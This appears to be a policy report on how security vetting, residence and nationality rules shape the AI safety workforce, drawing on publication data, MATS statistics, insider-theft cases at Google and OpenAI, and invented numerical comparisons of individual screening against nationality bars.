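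## How much does vetting affect who works in AI safety and where?

Vetting keeps some people out of some AI safety jobs, but nobody seems to have measured how much it changes the field as a whole. The United States, China and Western Europe produce the largest shares of published AI safety research. Research on bias in AI rarely requires vetting and is concentrated in similar places, so most of the concentration probably has other causes. Vetting is likely to matter most in a small part of the field, chiefly government work on chemical and biological risks.

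### Where do AI safety researchers work?

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so the best figures come from papers, staff counts and surveys. The largest dataset, *AI safety* from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. An article counts towards a country if at least one author works for an organisation there.

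| Country | Share of all AI safety articles | Share of the most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 30% |
| China | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 6% |
| India | 4% | 2% |
| Canada | 3% | 4% |
| Australia | 2% | 4% |

No African or Latin American country is in the top ten on either measure. India's output grew by 1,481 per cent over the period, but its articles averaged 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American articles. This gap may be partly because newer articles have had less time to be cited.

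ETO records where authors work, not their nationality, so a Brazilian at Berkeley counts towards the American total. Some articles lack affiliation data, which lowers every country's share. Paper counts are also a poor measure of vetted work, because people who run classified evaluations may never publish the results.

Staff counts give a better idea of how many jobs involve vetting. Dedicated AI safety organisations had very roughly 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025. About 85 of them, or 8 per cent, worked at the AI Security Institute and CAISI, and about 110 others worked on safety at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. More than four in five worked elsewhere, mostly in non-profits, universities and smaller companies, where jobs probably seldom require a clearance. The count leaves out many academics and Chinese groups and may understate the AI companies' teams, so the real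 split could be quite different.

There is less evidence on nationality. The closest large survey covers effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has drawn many people into AI safety. In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss found that 34.4 per cent of respondents lived in the United States and 13.5 per cent in the UK. London had 6.7 per cent and the San Francisco Bay Area 5.7 per cent, so most respondents lived outside both. About 7 per cent of the sample came from low- and middle-income countries, with about half of that group from Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

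Elsey and Moss also found that about a third of respondents in the UK had moved there from another country, compared with an eighth of those in the United States. Many respondents have nothing to do with AI, so these figures can't stand in for the nationalities of safety researchers.

### Age, education and training

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of about 125 people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals that humans intend. Most were under 30, and 84 per cent were men. The survey recruited almost all of them through a post on LessWrong, an English-language discussion site, so it could easily have missed researchers who don't read the site.

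More recent figures come from MATS, a twelve-week fellowship that trains new AI safety researchers. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for the summer 2026 cohort, up from 1,296 for the previous one. MATS made about 120 offers. The recorded share of applicants with doctorates fell from 28 to 8 per cent, but missing answers may explain much of the fall, because the education figures for 2026 add up to only 75 per cent.

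MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 918 of the 2026 applicants were men, 430 were women and 25 were non-binary. Mentors judged 8.3 per cent of the men and 7.0 per cent of the women good enough for a place, a gap that could be due to chance. Neither analysis breaks applicants down by nationality or country of residence, which would be more useful than gender for judging the effect of vetting.

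### Figures for AI researchers in general

People who argue about foreign staff often cite figures for all AI researchers. Khawam and Schnabel, for example, cite a finding from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown, that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. They also cite the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. By their account, 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. They add that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

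All these figures are second-hand, and their years and populations come from Khawam and Schnabel's account. The CSET figure doesn't show how many people a citizenship requirement would exclude, because it would include a naturalised American who grew up in Delhi and an American-born researcher who studied in Paris. MacroPolo measures where people studied, which is also different from citizenship.

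The 72 per cent figure looks too high for the group it supposedly describes. If 38 per cent of leading researchers studied in China and 72 per cent of those work in America, only about 11 per cent of leading researchers studied in China and work anywhere else. Yet 31 per cent of the most-cited AI articles have authors at Chinese organisations, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The two numbers need not match, since one counts people and the other counts articles, but the gap suggests that the 72 per cent describes a narrower group, perhaps an elite tier. The figure is worth checking against MacroPolo's original before relying on it.

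American organisations had authors on 36 per cent of the most-cited articles in AI as a whole, compared with 30 per cent in AI safety. The two figures may cover different periods, but published safety research doesn't seem to be more American than other AI research. Chinese organisations have a smaller share in safety than in AI generally. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* had already suggested this with data to the end of 2023. British or American vetting probably isn't the reason, because researchers in China can publish without it.

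### Has anyone measured the effect directly?

No employer or researcher appears to have published counts of vacancies by clearance requirement, applicants rejected for not meeting residency requirements, or researchers who changed subject or never applied because of vetting. Any of these would be a direct measure of vetting's effect on who works in AI safety and where.

Of the eight AI Security Institute listings discussed earlier, three require SC, a fourth is open only to UK nationals, and the other four only prefer people who are eligible for a clearance. All three chemical and biological posts have a firm residence or nationality barrier, but among the other five listings only the security engineer's does. This suggests that the effect of vetting varies greatly by topic, though eight listings are too few to represent the institute's hiring, let alone the field's.

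The number of vacancies also changes over time. The AI Security Institute's careers page listed no open technical roles in late November 2026, so neither Hannah, who has lived in Britain all her life, nor the São Paulo biologist could have got a technical job there then.

### How vetting could change the field

The most obvious effect of vetting is that employers reject candidates they would otherwise have hired, as the institute would probably reject the biologist for the biological-models post. Somebody else usually fills the post, so the field loses the difference between the two people's work, which may be small or very large. If no suitable resident applies, the post stays empty and the field loses all the work the candidate would have done.

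Delay matters more in a young field like AI safety. Under the ten-year figure for DV, a foreigner would need to have moved to Britain by 18 to qualify at 28. Most of the researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed were under 30, so very few immigrants among similar researchers could meet that figure. The models they trained to evaluate may be long out of date by the time they qualify.

Vetting requirements may keep many people from applying at all. Somebody in Nairobi who reads that applicants "normally" need five years of residence will probably not apply, even though the institute might have made an exception. Employers have no record of such people, so an employer that looked only at its rejected applicants would underestimate the effect of vetting, perhaps badly.

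Other researchers may move to a hub early to qualify for vetting. A researcher could take an ordinary job in London to build up years of residence, which would add to the concentration of talent there before she had done any vetted work. Such moves raise the foreign share of the hub's workforce and exclusion through vetting lowers it, so if both were common, a count by nationality could show no effect.

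Finally, researchers may choose topics they can work on without permission. The São Paulo biologist could study openly released protein models or write about biosecurity policy. The total number of AI safety researchers would stay the same, but the teams that test unreleased models for biological risks would lose her. A similar shift may be happening in cybersecurity, where the most capable models are often available only to approved partners. Nobody knows how common these shifts are.

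### What local knowledge might be missing?

When vetting keeps people from working on a topic, that topic may also lose knowledge that is hard to find in the hubs. Language is the best-documented example. Safety filters designed and tested mainly in English can fail when people write in languages with little training data, or mix two languages, such as Hindi and English, in one sentence. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes the harm from these failures as falling mostly on people who are already marginalised.

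Most research on model weaknesses in languages such as Yoruba needs no vetting, because anyone can test a released model. The difficulty is in testing models before release. The AI Security Institute gets early access to several leading models, so its staff can report a weakness before the public encounters it. A tester in Lagos who knows how people there write might catch something the staff would miss, but she would usually have to wait until the model was released.

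Researchers and organisers in Africa and Asia describe a wider problem. The organiser of AI Safety Nigeria, who wrote *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People* (March 2026), thinks that African safety work exists but the international community doesn't see it, and proposes connecting African researchers to groups abroad. In India, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab said at the February 2026 launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI that organisations from the Global South remain underrepresented, although AI is spreading quickly there in critical sectors (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026).

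Part of the difficulty is a lack of institutions. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states it examined showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and that none had a dedicated AI safety institute. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that a country without such an institute has to rely on tests done elsewhere. Those tests may not cover its languages or institutions. Abolishing British residence rules would let a few Kenyans work in London but would not give Kenya the means to test the systems it imports.

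The barriers in these accounts are visibility, connections and weak institutions. People who never come close to getting a job that requires vetting have little reason to complain about it, so the accounts can't show that vetting is harmless. None of them comes from Latin America, the São Paulo biologist's region.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that none of 2,182 published AI safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. Because the papers were published, most of the researchers probably needed no clearance to write them. Their choice of subject must have had causes other than vetting.

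### Visas, money and contacts

Visas could explain much of what looks like an effect of vetting. Graduate study is a common way into the American hub, and in 2025 the United States refused 61 per cent of Indian applicants for F-1 student visas, according to ICEF Monitor's *Visa rejections climb in the US for international students from key markets* (2026). Refusal rates reached 70 or 80 per cent for several countries. In June 2025 the US government imposed a travel ban on 19 countries, more than half of them African, and stopped issuing F-1 visas to affected students. South American refusal rates held steady, according to BUILA's *US visa refusals hit decade high*, so visas may be less of an obstacle for the biologist than for an equally good student in Dhaka.

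Skilled workers face a separate system. *H-1B Work Visa Trends* (2026), by the immigration services company Boundless, reports that an American employer must now pay $100,000 for each H-1B petition for a worker it hires from abroad. The visa lottery also favours better-paid jobs. In the latest round, it selected 68 per cent of candidates at the third of four wage levels and 40 per cent at entry level. A leading AI company can afford the fee and the higher salary more easily than a small safety non-profit can.

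Salaries probably also pull researchers towards the hubs. The AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base pay of its technical staff, presumably because ordinary civil service pay would not attract them. A researcher may leave Nairobi for such a salary whether or not the job involves a security check.

Training programmes also draw people to the same places. Most fellows in the summer 2026 MATS cohort were due to attend in person in Berkeley, with London as a fallback for those who couldn't get a US visa, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*. MATS describes three selection stages, none of which is a security check. It pays each fellow $15,000, provides $12,000 worth of computing power and covers housing and travel, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Someone who doesn't win a place may lack both the time and the computing power to do similar work at home.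 One view in the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* is that the field lacks talent more than money, but even if that is right, the money may not reach a researcher in Lagos.

Contacts also matter. In its own analysis of five cohorts, MATS (2026) found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type. Such referees are easiest to meet in the hubs. When MATS asked former fellows in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 of the 123 who replied named better research or technical skills, 24 named professional connections and 21 named a mentor's reference. Respondents were self-selected and probably among the more successful, but their answers fit the idea that people get jobs partly through contacts. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* warns that money and strict visa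 rules could shut African developers out of these networks.

Time zones explain less of who works where. Lagos is never more than an hour from London time and São Paulo is three or four hours behind, so colleagues could share most of a working day. If time zones were the main obstacle, London employers would have many remote staff in Nigeria. Joint work is much harder between Bengaluru and San Francisco, which are more than 12 hours apart.

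The location of employers seems to matter more than vetting. The AI Security Institute offers staff only occasional remote work abroad, so the biologist would have to leave Brazil to work there even if it abolished vetting.

Research on bias in AI allows a rough test of vetting's effect, because its researchers mostly face the same visas, salaries and university system as those in AI safety but seldom need vetting. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 1,145 authors in the United States, 241 in China and 183 in the UK, but only 64 in India. South Asia, Africa and Latin America are all substantially underrepresented. A few countries can therefore dominate a field even when vetting is rare. Vetting could still make AI safety somewhat more concentrated, but this comparison is too rough to detect that.

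### An illustration with 1,000 people

An invented example shows how vetting combines with the other barriers. Suppose 1,000 people abroad have the skills for British AI safety jobs that require clearance. Only 300 could move to Britain, because the rest can't get a visa, can't afford to move or won't leave their families. Of the 300, 90 meet the residence rule, perhaps because they left Britain recently and officials still count their earlier years there.

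| Conditions | Eligible | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Must move to Britain and meet the residence rule | 90 | 910 |
| Must move to Britain, no residence rule | 300 | 700 |
| May work remotely, no residence rule | 1,000 | 0 |

Dropping the residence rule raises the number of eligible people from 90 to 300. The other 700 remain excluded unless employers also allow remote work. Allowing remote work but keeping the residence rule would help only those of the 700 who already meet the rule, who may be few.

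The gain from dropping the residence rule also depends on visas. If stricter visa policy cut the number of people who could move from 300 to 100, and the same proportion met the rule, dropping it would raise the number eligible from 30 to 100, a gain of 70 instead of 210. A government that relaxed vetting while tightening visas might see little change and wrongly conclude that vetting had never mattered.

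If there are ten posts, employers will hire ten people whether 90 or 300 are eligible. The larger pool should contain better candidates, but the benefit depends on how well employers can recognise them. MATS found that information in applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so employers would probably miss some of the better candidates.

Employers and training programmes could replace most of the invented numbers with real ones.

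| Invented number | Data that would replace it | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 qualified people abroad | Skills test results by country of residence | MATS and similar programmes |
| 300 able to move | Visa decisions, and a survey of qualified people about money, family and willingness to move | Governments and training programmes |
| 90 who meet the residence rule | Applicants' dates of residence in Britain | The AI Security Institute |
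| 700 who could only work remotely | The same survey, plus the number of posts that employers could offer remotely | Training programmes and employers |

Measuring deterrence would take more effort, because it concerns people who never apply. Researchers could show qualified people abroad similar job adverts with and without a residence requirement, and ask which jobs they would apply for. The AI Security Institute may also offer a natural experiment. If the Institute did lengthen the residence period it requires for SC from two years to five during 2026, it could check whether the share of applicants from abroad fell afterwards for otherwise similar posts.

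## Do nationality, residence and credit checks reduce the risk of theft or sabotage?

Background checks probably keep some thieves and saboteurs out of AI companies, but two recent insider cases show how much they can miss. Google and OpenAI each hired an engineer who had lived in the United States for about a decade or longer, and both men held green cards at the time of the conduct that led to charges. Checks on individuals are easier to justify than a bar on all foreigners, which turns away far more innocent people for each hostile one it stops.

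### The case for the checks

The argument for considering nationality is that a government can threaten its own citizens, or their relatives at home, so even an honest researcher may later face a demand that she cannot safely refuse. An interview before she starts work would not reveal such a demand, because nobody has made it yet.

In February 2025, the US Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources held a hearing on foreign researchers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories (*Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer, said that Chinese law can compel citizens to share information, regardless of who owns it. Senator James Risch added that the Chinese authorities harm the families of people who give up China for American citizenship.

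Residence requirements address a different risk. If nobody can check what an applicant did for the past ten years, she could have spent some of them working for a foreign intelligence service. A long requirement also slows infiltration, because the service must wait years for its recruit to qualify, and it may lose her loyalty in the meantime.

Geraldine Richmond, a former under secretary at the Department of Energy, gave the senators an example of how debt could tempt an otherwise loyal person. She had received a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work in China. She said that she had no mortgage to pay, but that other people do.

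These arguments are stronger because a company cannot recover stolen model weights. It can dismiss the thief and change every password, but the copy will still work. Gekker and colleagues warn that one compromised insider could take years of research in minutes, and say model weights could be worth billions of dollars. A saboteur might not need to take anything. For example, an evaluator working for a hostile state could report that a dangerous model was safe, and the developer might release it before anyone noticed.

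### The dispute over the national laboratories

Senator Tom Cotton said at the hearing that about 40,000 foreign scientists had been in the laboratories in the most recent year with data, and that one in five was Chinese or Russian. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the laboratories in the first Trump administration, said that Chinese nationals employed there had stolen inventions and taken them to China. He wanted officials to refuse nationals of adversary countries by default and grant waivers when they saw good reason.

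The Senate Intelligence Committee had approved a similar bill by 17 votes to none, but it did not become law. Congress passed a narrower ban for nuclear weapons laboratories. It covers nationals of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the energy secretary can waive it.

Richmond, who held a similar post under President Biden, agreed that the threat from China was serious and growing, but she preferred to match the controls to the research and the person. Her department used a risk matrix, which listed sensitive technologies and the controls each required. Its staff checked visitors' backgrounds and decided which projects they could join. She feared that a broad ban would also stop work that scientists intended to publish anyway.

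Senator Angus King asked what the country would lose by shutting out brilliant researchers. Richmond gave examples of Chinese scientists who still contribute to American laboratories, and said that 81 per cent of Chinese graduates were still in the United States after ten years. Senator Martin Heinrich pointed out that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who worked on the first atomic bomb, came from countries the United States fought in the Second World War.

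Excluding someone can also help a rival directly. Senator Bill Cassidy recalled a scientist who lost his clearance in America and went on to help build China's missile programme. Cassidy didn't name him, but the description fits Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who left for China in 1955.

Neither side told senators how often foreign researchers steal compared with American ones, which was the figure they most needed. Cotton gave figures for the number of scientists, but not for how many were thieves. Dabbar described several alarming cases but did not say how many there were in all. Richmond said that no worrying dispute over a visitor had reached her, which could mean that the screening worked or that it missed people.

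Waivers may also let in fewer people in practice than their terms suggest. Dabbar wanted under secretaries to approve every such hire, visit and meeting, with no power to delegate. At the current rate of about 8,000 Chinese and Russian scientists a year, they would have to make about 32 decisions every working day. Many useful people would probably be refused, or give up, because nobody had time to consider them.

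Both sides were discussing only some foreigners. Cotton said he was not talking about permanent residents, and the proposed bans named a handful of countries, so they would not cover the biologist from São Paulo. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, by contrast, treated Brazilian and Chinese nationals the same way.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree. Google hired him in 2019, and he became a permanent resident in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

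Evidence at Ding's trial showed that he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The department does not list model weights among the files. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another.

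In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out part of the verdict on 20 August. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge ruled that the evidence was too weak for a rational jury to find that Ding knew or intended this when he copied the files.

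Ding's convictions for stealing AI trade secrets stand, but he is no longer convicted of espionage. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. Gekker and colleagues describe the theft as being for China's benefit, but they published their paper in July, before the ruling.

### The OpenAI engineer

Abdulrahman Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States, according to a Justice Department statement reported by Mint. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The maximum sentence is five years. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not reached trial.

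On 30 September, OpenAI's security staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The criminal complaint alleges that Alfozan put it there about two days earlier, according to the National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. It also alleges that security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that the company used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials.

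Prosecutors also say Alfozan often exchanged messages with a representative of the Saudi royal family, who allegedly offered him a chance to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. They say a member of the Saudi military paid for a flight for Alfozan's wife and son, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

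This evidence does not prove that he worked for the Saudi government, and the complaint does not establish that the government directed him. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

In November Alfozan's lawyer told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the release request wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. The judge released him on a $1 million bond, and the trial should take place in January.

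### Would the usual rules have kept them out?

The table applies four simple rules to the two men at different points in their careers. It assumes that both lived in the United States continuously after arriving. Including Alfozan does not imply that he is guilty.

| Rule | Ding when hired, 2019 | Ding when copying began, 2022 | Alfozan when hired, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens only | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
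| No foreign persons, as export law defines them | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Five years' residence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ten years' residence | Excluded, by about a year | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the citizenship rule excludes both men throughout, and American employers are generally not allowed to require citizenship for ordinary jobs. The rule might soon have stopped excluding Alfozan, since his lawyers said he was already applying for citizenship.

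A deeper check when Google hired Ding in 2019 would probably have found little against him. According to the evidence at trial, his talks with the first Chinese company took place around June 2022, so only a later check could have discovered them. An interview about foreign ties might have worked better with Alfozan, but only if the alleged contacts had already begun and he had been willing to admit them.

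Debt does not seem to explain either case. Prosecutors presented Ding as trying to build a company, and they argued against Alfozan's release partly because of his "considerable resources".

Two cases are far too few to judge the checks by. They show how people can get through, but not how many the rules have stopped. If a residence or citizenship rule had turned away a would-be thief, there would have been no theft and no trial, and probably nobody would know.

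### What can known spies tell us?

At the hearing, Heinrich called financial distress "probably the leading red flag" that someone is open to recruitment, but he cited no evidence. He was talking about staff who had just lost their jobs, some of them with high-level clearances. A credit check at hiring would not have predicted distress caused by a later job loss. Debt could still be a good warning sign, but debt at hiring may be a poor predictor of who will be desperate for money years later.

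Some of the most damaging American spies would have passed any nationality or residence test. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who both sold secrets to Moscow for years, were American-born. Cassidy told the hearing about two more recent suspects, apparently American citizens, arrested for passing defence information to China, though he admitted he was vague about the details.

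The traits that convicted spies share may not be typical of all spies, because convictions cover only those who got caught and investigators do not search everywhere equally. Suppose an organisation has 100 spies, 50 of them foreign-born and 50 native-born. If investigators watch the foreign-born more closely, they might catch 30 of them but only 10 of the native-born. Three-quarters of the known spies would then be foreign-born, even though the two groups had produced the same number.

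The bias can also make a check look less useful than it is. Only citizens can normally hold an American clearance, so most people who betray classified secrets will be citizens, however trustworthy foreigners are. If vetters already reject applicants with heavy debts, few convicted spies will have had such debts when they were hired, and debt will look harmless in the records because the check worked.

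A list of spies also leaves out the people they need to be compared with. Money troubles among 30 per cent of spies would be a useful warning sign if the rate among their honest colleagues were 5 per cent, but not if it were also 30 per cent. A good study would record the debts and foreign ties of everyone an organisation hired, follow them over time, and compare those who later stole with those who did not. Because spies are so rare, even this study might need hundreds of thousands of people to find more than a handful.

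The US Navy study discussed earlier was large enough, but it measured how often officials refused or withdrew clearances, not how often people spied, so it cannot show whether foreign-born staff were more or less dangerous than the rest.

### An individual screen compared with a nationality bar

An invented example shows how the rarity of spies affects both kinds of rule. Suppose 10,000 people apply for sensitive jobs and 10 of them intend to steal or sabotage something. An individual screen catches 80 per cent of these hostile applicants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the innocent ones. It stops 8 hostile applicants and rejects about 500 innocent ones, or about 62 for each hostile applicant stopped.

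Now suppose that 4,000 of the applicants are foreign and that each is three times as likely to be hostile as a domestic applicant. On average, between six and seven of the 10 hostile applicants would be foreign. A nationality bar would stop them and miss the other three or so, but it would also turn away 3,993 innocent foreigners.

| Result | Individual screen | Nationality bar | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
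| Hostile people stopped | 8 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Hostile people missed | 2 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Innocent people rejected | 500 | 3,993 | 4,293 |
| Innocent people rejected per hostile person stopped | 62 | 599 | 460 |

In this example, the screen stops more hostile people than the bar and rejects about an eighth as many innocent ones. Even if all 10 hostile applicants were foreign, the bar would reject 399 innocent people for each hostile one it stopped, because nearly all foreign applicants are innocent.

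The best argument for a nationality bar is that the screen may work less well on people whose records are abroad. If it caught only 40 per cent of hostile foreigners, but still 80 per cent of other hostile people, it would miss 4.7 people in total, more than the bar does. If it caught 60 per cent of hostile foreigners, it would miss the same number as the bar. Better access to foreign records would therefore weaken the case for the bar.

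An employer could also use both the original screen and the bar. Adding the bar would stop 1.3 more hostile people and reject almost 3,800 more innocent ones. That is about 2,845 innocent people rejected for each extra hostile person stopped, far more than the average of 460 in the table.

### When is a costly screen worth it?

Rejecting 62 innocent people to stop one hostile person may be worthwhile if that person could steal something valuable enough. Suppose that each wrongful rejection costs society $100,000 in lost work, and that a hostile employee has a 5 per cent chance of carrying out a theft that does $1 billion of damage. The 62 rejections would then cost $6.2 million, while stopping the hostile employee would save $50 million on average.

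| Policy | Cost of innocent rejections per hostile person stopped | Worth it if a theft costs $1 billion? | Worth it if a theft costs $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual screen | $6 million | Yes | Yes |
| Nationality bar alone | $60 million | No | Yes |
| Adding the bar to the screen | $285 million per extra person | No | Yes |

If a theft does $10 billion of harm, stopping one hostile person is worth $500 million, and the benefits of even the harshest policy exceed its costs. Someone who believes that stolen weights could lead to a catastrophe can therefore support a nationality bar without thinking badly of foreigners. But almost any rule can be justified this way if the assumed harm is large enough, so the estimate of harm needs as much scrutiny as the rule.

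The result depends just as much on the other numbers. If safeguards inside the company cut a hostile employee's chance of success from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, stopping that employee would be worth only $50 million, even if a successful theft cost $10 billion. The individual screen would still be worth its cost, but the bar would not.

In AI safety, wrongly rejecting a candidate may also cost far more than $100,000. If a rejected evaluator would have found a dangerous flaw that her replacement missed, excluding her could cause the kind of disaster the screen was meant to prevent. An employer that counts only thefts would overlook this harm.

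### How do security experts rate background checks?

The paper by Gekker and colleagues gives some idea of how specialists weigh these costs and benefits. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible security projects from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted the ratings to a scale from −10 to 100, on which a 5 became 100 and a 4 only 10.

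Experts rated the importance of government-supported background checks for sensitive staff at an average of 24.2 points. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage scored highest, with 46.9, and the tenth most important project scored 35.2. The experts rated background checks above a standard for testing companies' defences with simulated attacks, which scored 18.0. They disagreed about background checks more than about most projects, and the scale is so steep that one or two very high ratings can raise the average a great deal.

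Background checks did better on cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated by dividing importance by the effort required and the number of similar projects already under way. The checks ranked eleventh on the raw scores, and moved up to tenth in the published list only after the researchers merged three overlapping projects and added the next-ranked one.

These scores are the opinions of a small group and do not measure how many thefts the checks prevent. The experts rated government help with investigating individuals, including their finances and foreign contacts, but were not asked about a nationality bar or a minimum period of residence. According to the paper, overly restrictive rules can slow research and put off talented people.

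## Could people outside the hubs be vetted in other ways?

Individual checks reject far fewer innocent people than a nationality bar, but they work badly on people whose records are abroad. Vetters could try to fix this by asking about an applicant's contacts instead of her nationality, relying on another government's investigation, accepting foreign documents in place of British or American ones, or letting a trusted institution vouch for her. Some of these methods are already used in the arms trade and in research on social media, but nobody seems to have measured how many thieves any of them stops.

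### Judging contacts instead of nationality

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the American rules on exporting weapons and technical data about them. Before 2011, when an American manufacturer got permission to share such data with a British company, the company's employees who were citizens of other countries generally needed separate approval. Foreign companies objected that sorting staff by nationality was a heavy burden and conflicted with human rights laws at home. In response, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) added section 126.18, which lets companies screen employees by their ties to other countries rather than by nationality.

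The current wording is in *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The company must screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries under American arms restrictions. These include regular travel to such a country; a home, business relationship or salary there; recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals; and any other conduct that suggests the employee might pass the data on.

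Nationality alone does not prohibit access. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from any of eight countries, the company must presume she is a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. According to FindLaw, a legal website, the eight are Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela.

The company does most of the vetting. It identifies the staff who need the data, asks about their ties and decides whether anything they disclose is serious. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from DDTC, the State Department office that runs the scheme, calls this a discretionary standard and tells companies to ask for a ruling only as a last resort. An employee who passes signs a non-disclosure agreement. The company keeps its screening records for five years and must show them to DDTC on request.

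The São Paulo biologist would have a fair chance under this test if she worked for a British company with the right American licence, because the test has no minimum period of residence and Brazil is not one of the eight countries. She might have to explain a long collaboration with a laboratory in Beijing or visits to a cousin in Caracas. The State Department wrote in 2011 that it did not intend to reject people merely for family ties or travel that posed no risk of diversion. A cautious company might still reject them, and many ordinary scientists have colleagues in China because Chinese organisations contribute to so much AI research.

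The exemption leaves out many other people. It covers only unclassified material and regular employees, so a freelance evaluator would usually not qualify. In 2011 the department declined to extend it to universities. The employee must also receive the data where the company operates and within the terms of the company's licence, so a British company with no Brazilian office could not use the exemption to send data to the biologist in São Paulo. An AI developer in San Francisco could not use it for its own foreign staff either, because it applies only to foreign companies, foreign governments and international organisations.

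A spy can pass the contacts test by hiding her contacts. When the department first proposed the test, one critic wanted to keep judging people by nationality and cited the recent prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. Officials replied that all three were naturalised Americans, so the new rule would not have affected their prosecutions, and that all three would have failed the contacts test if it had applied to them. But officials knew about the men's contacts after criminal investigations, and an employer with a questionnaire might have learned much less.

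The list of countries can also leave out relevant ones. Saudi Arabia is not among the eight, so the presumption of risk would not have applied to the ties that prosecutors allege in the OpenAI case.

### Graded vetting inside an AI company

Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to adapt the contacts test for their own staff by building it into technology control plans. They list the elements that BIS looks for in such a plan, including physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. They would add logs of what employees ask a model and what it answers. In other industries a record of who opened which file may be enough, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

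The depth of vetting would depend on the harm a person could do:

- Most employees would face only a check of their legal status and of government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or run chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber evaluations, would also have to answer questions about their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The company would weigh foreign influence and financial weakness much as officials do for a clearance.

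The draft SL5 standard grades jobs in a similar way. Under Khawam and Schnabel's version, the biologist's evaluation work would put her in the middle group, and she would not need years of American residence. Her employer would still need some way to check her answers, and most of the evidence would be in Brazil. The logs might partly make up for this, since they could expose misuse by someone who had lied on the form, though perhaps only after that person had seen something dangerous.

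Graded vetting also cannot replace an export licence. While an application is pending, the employer must keep the employee away from the controlled work. Khawam and Schnabel expect most staff never to need controlled information, so the delay would affect only a small number of jobs.

Chinese nationals face a harder limit, because the government's stated policy under the arms rules is to refuse them a licence. An AI company cannot always predict whether a model's answer will fall under those rules or under the more flexible Commerce Department ones. Khawam and Schnabel therefore think companies may have to exclude Chinese nationals from evaluations designed to draw out weapons-related answers, though not from models in general.

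Suppose a Chinese biologist has worked in California for eight years on temporary visas and has no troubling contacts. Her employer might still have to keep her off a team that the São Paulo biologist could join in her first month. Khawam and Schnabel call China the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers, so this exception would affect many people.

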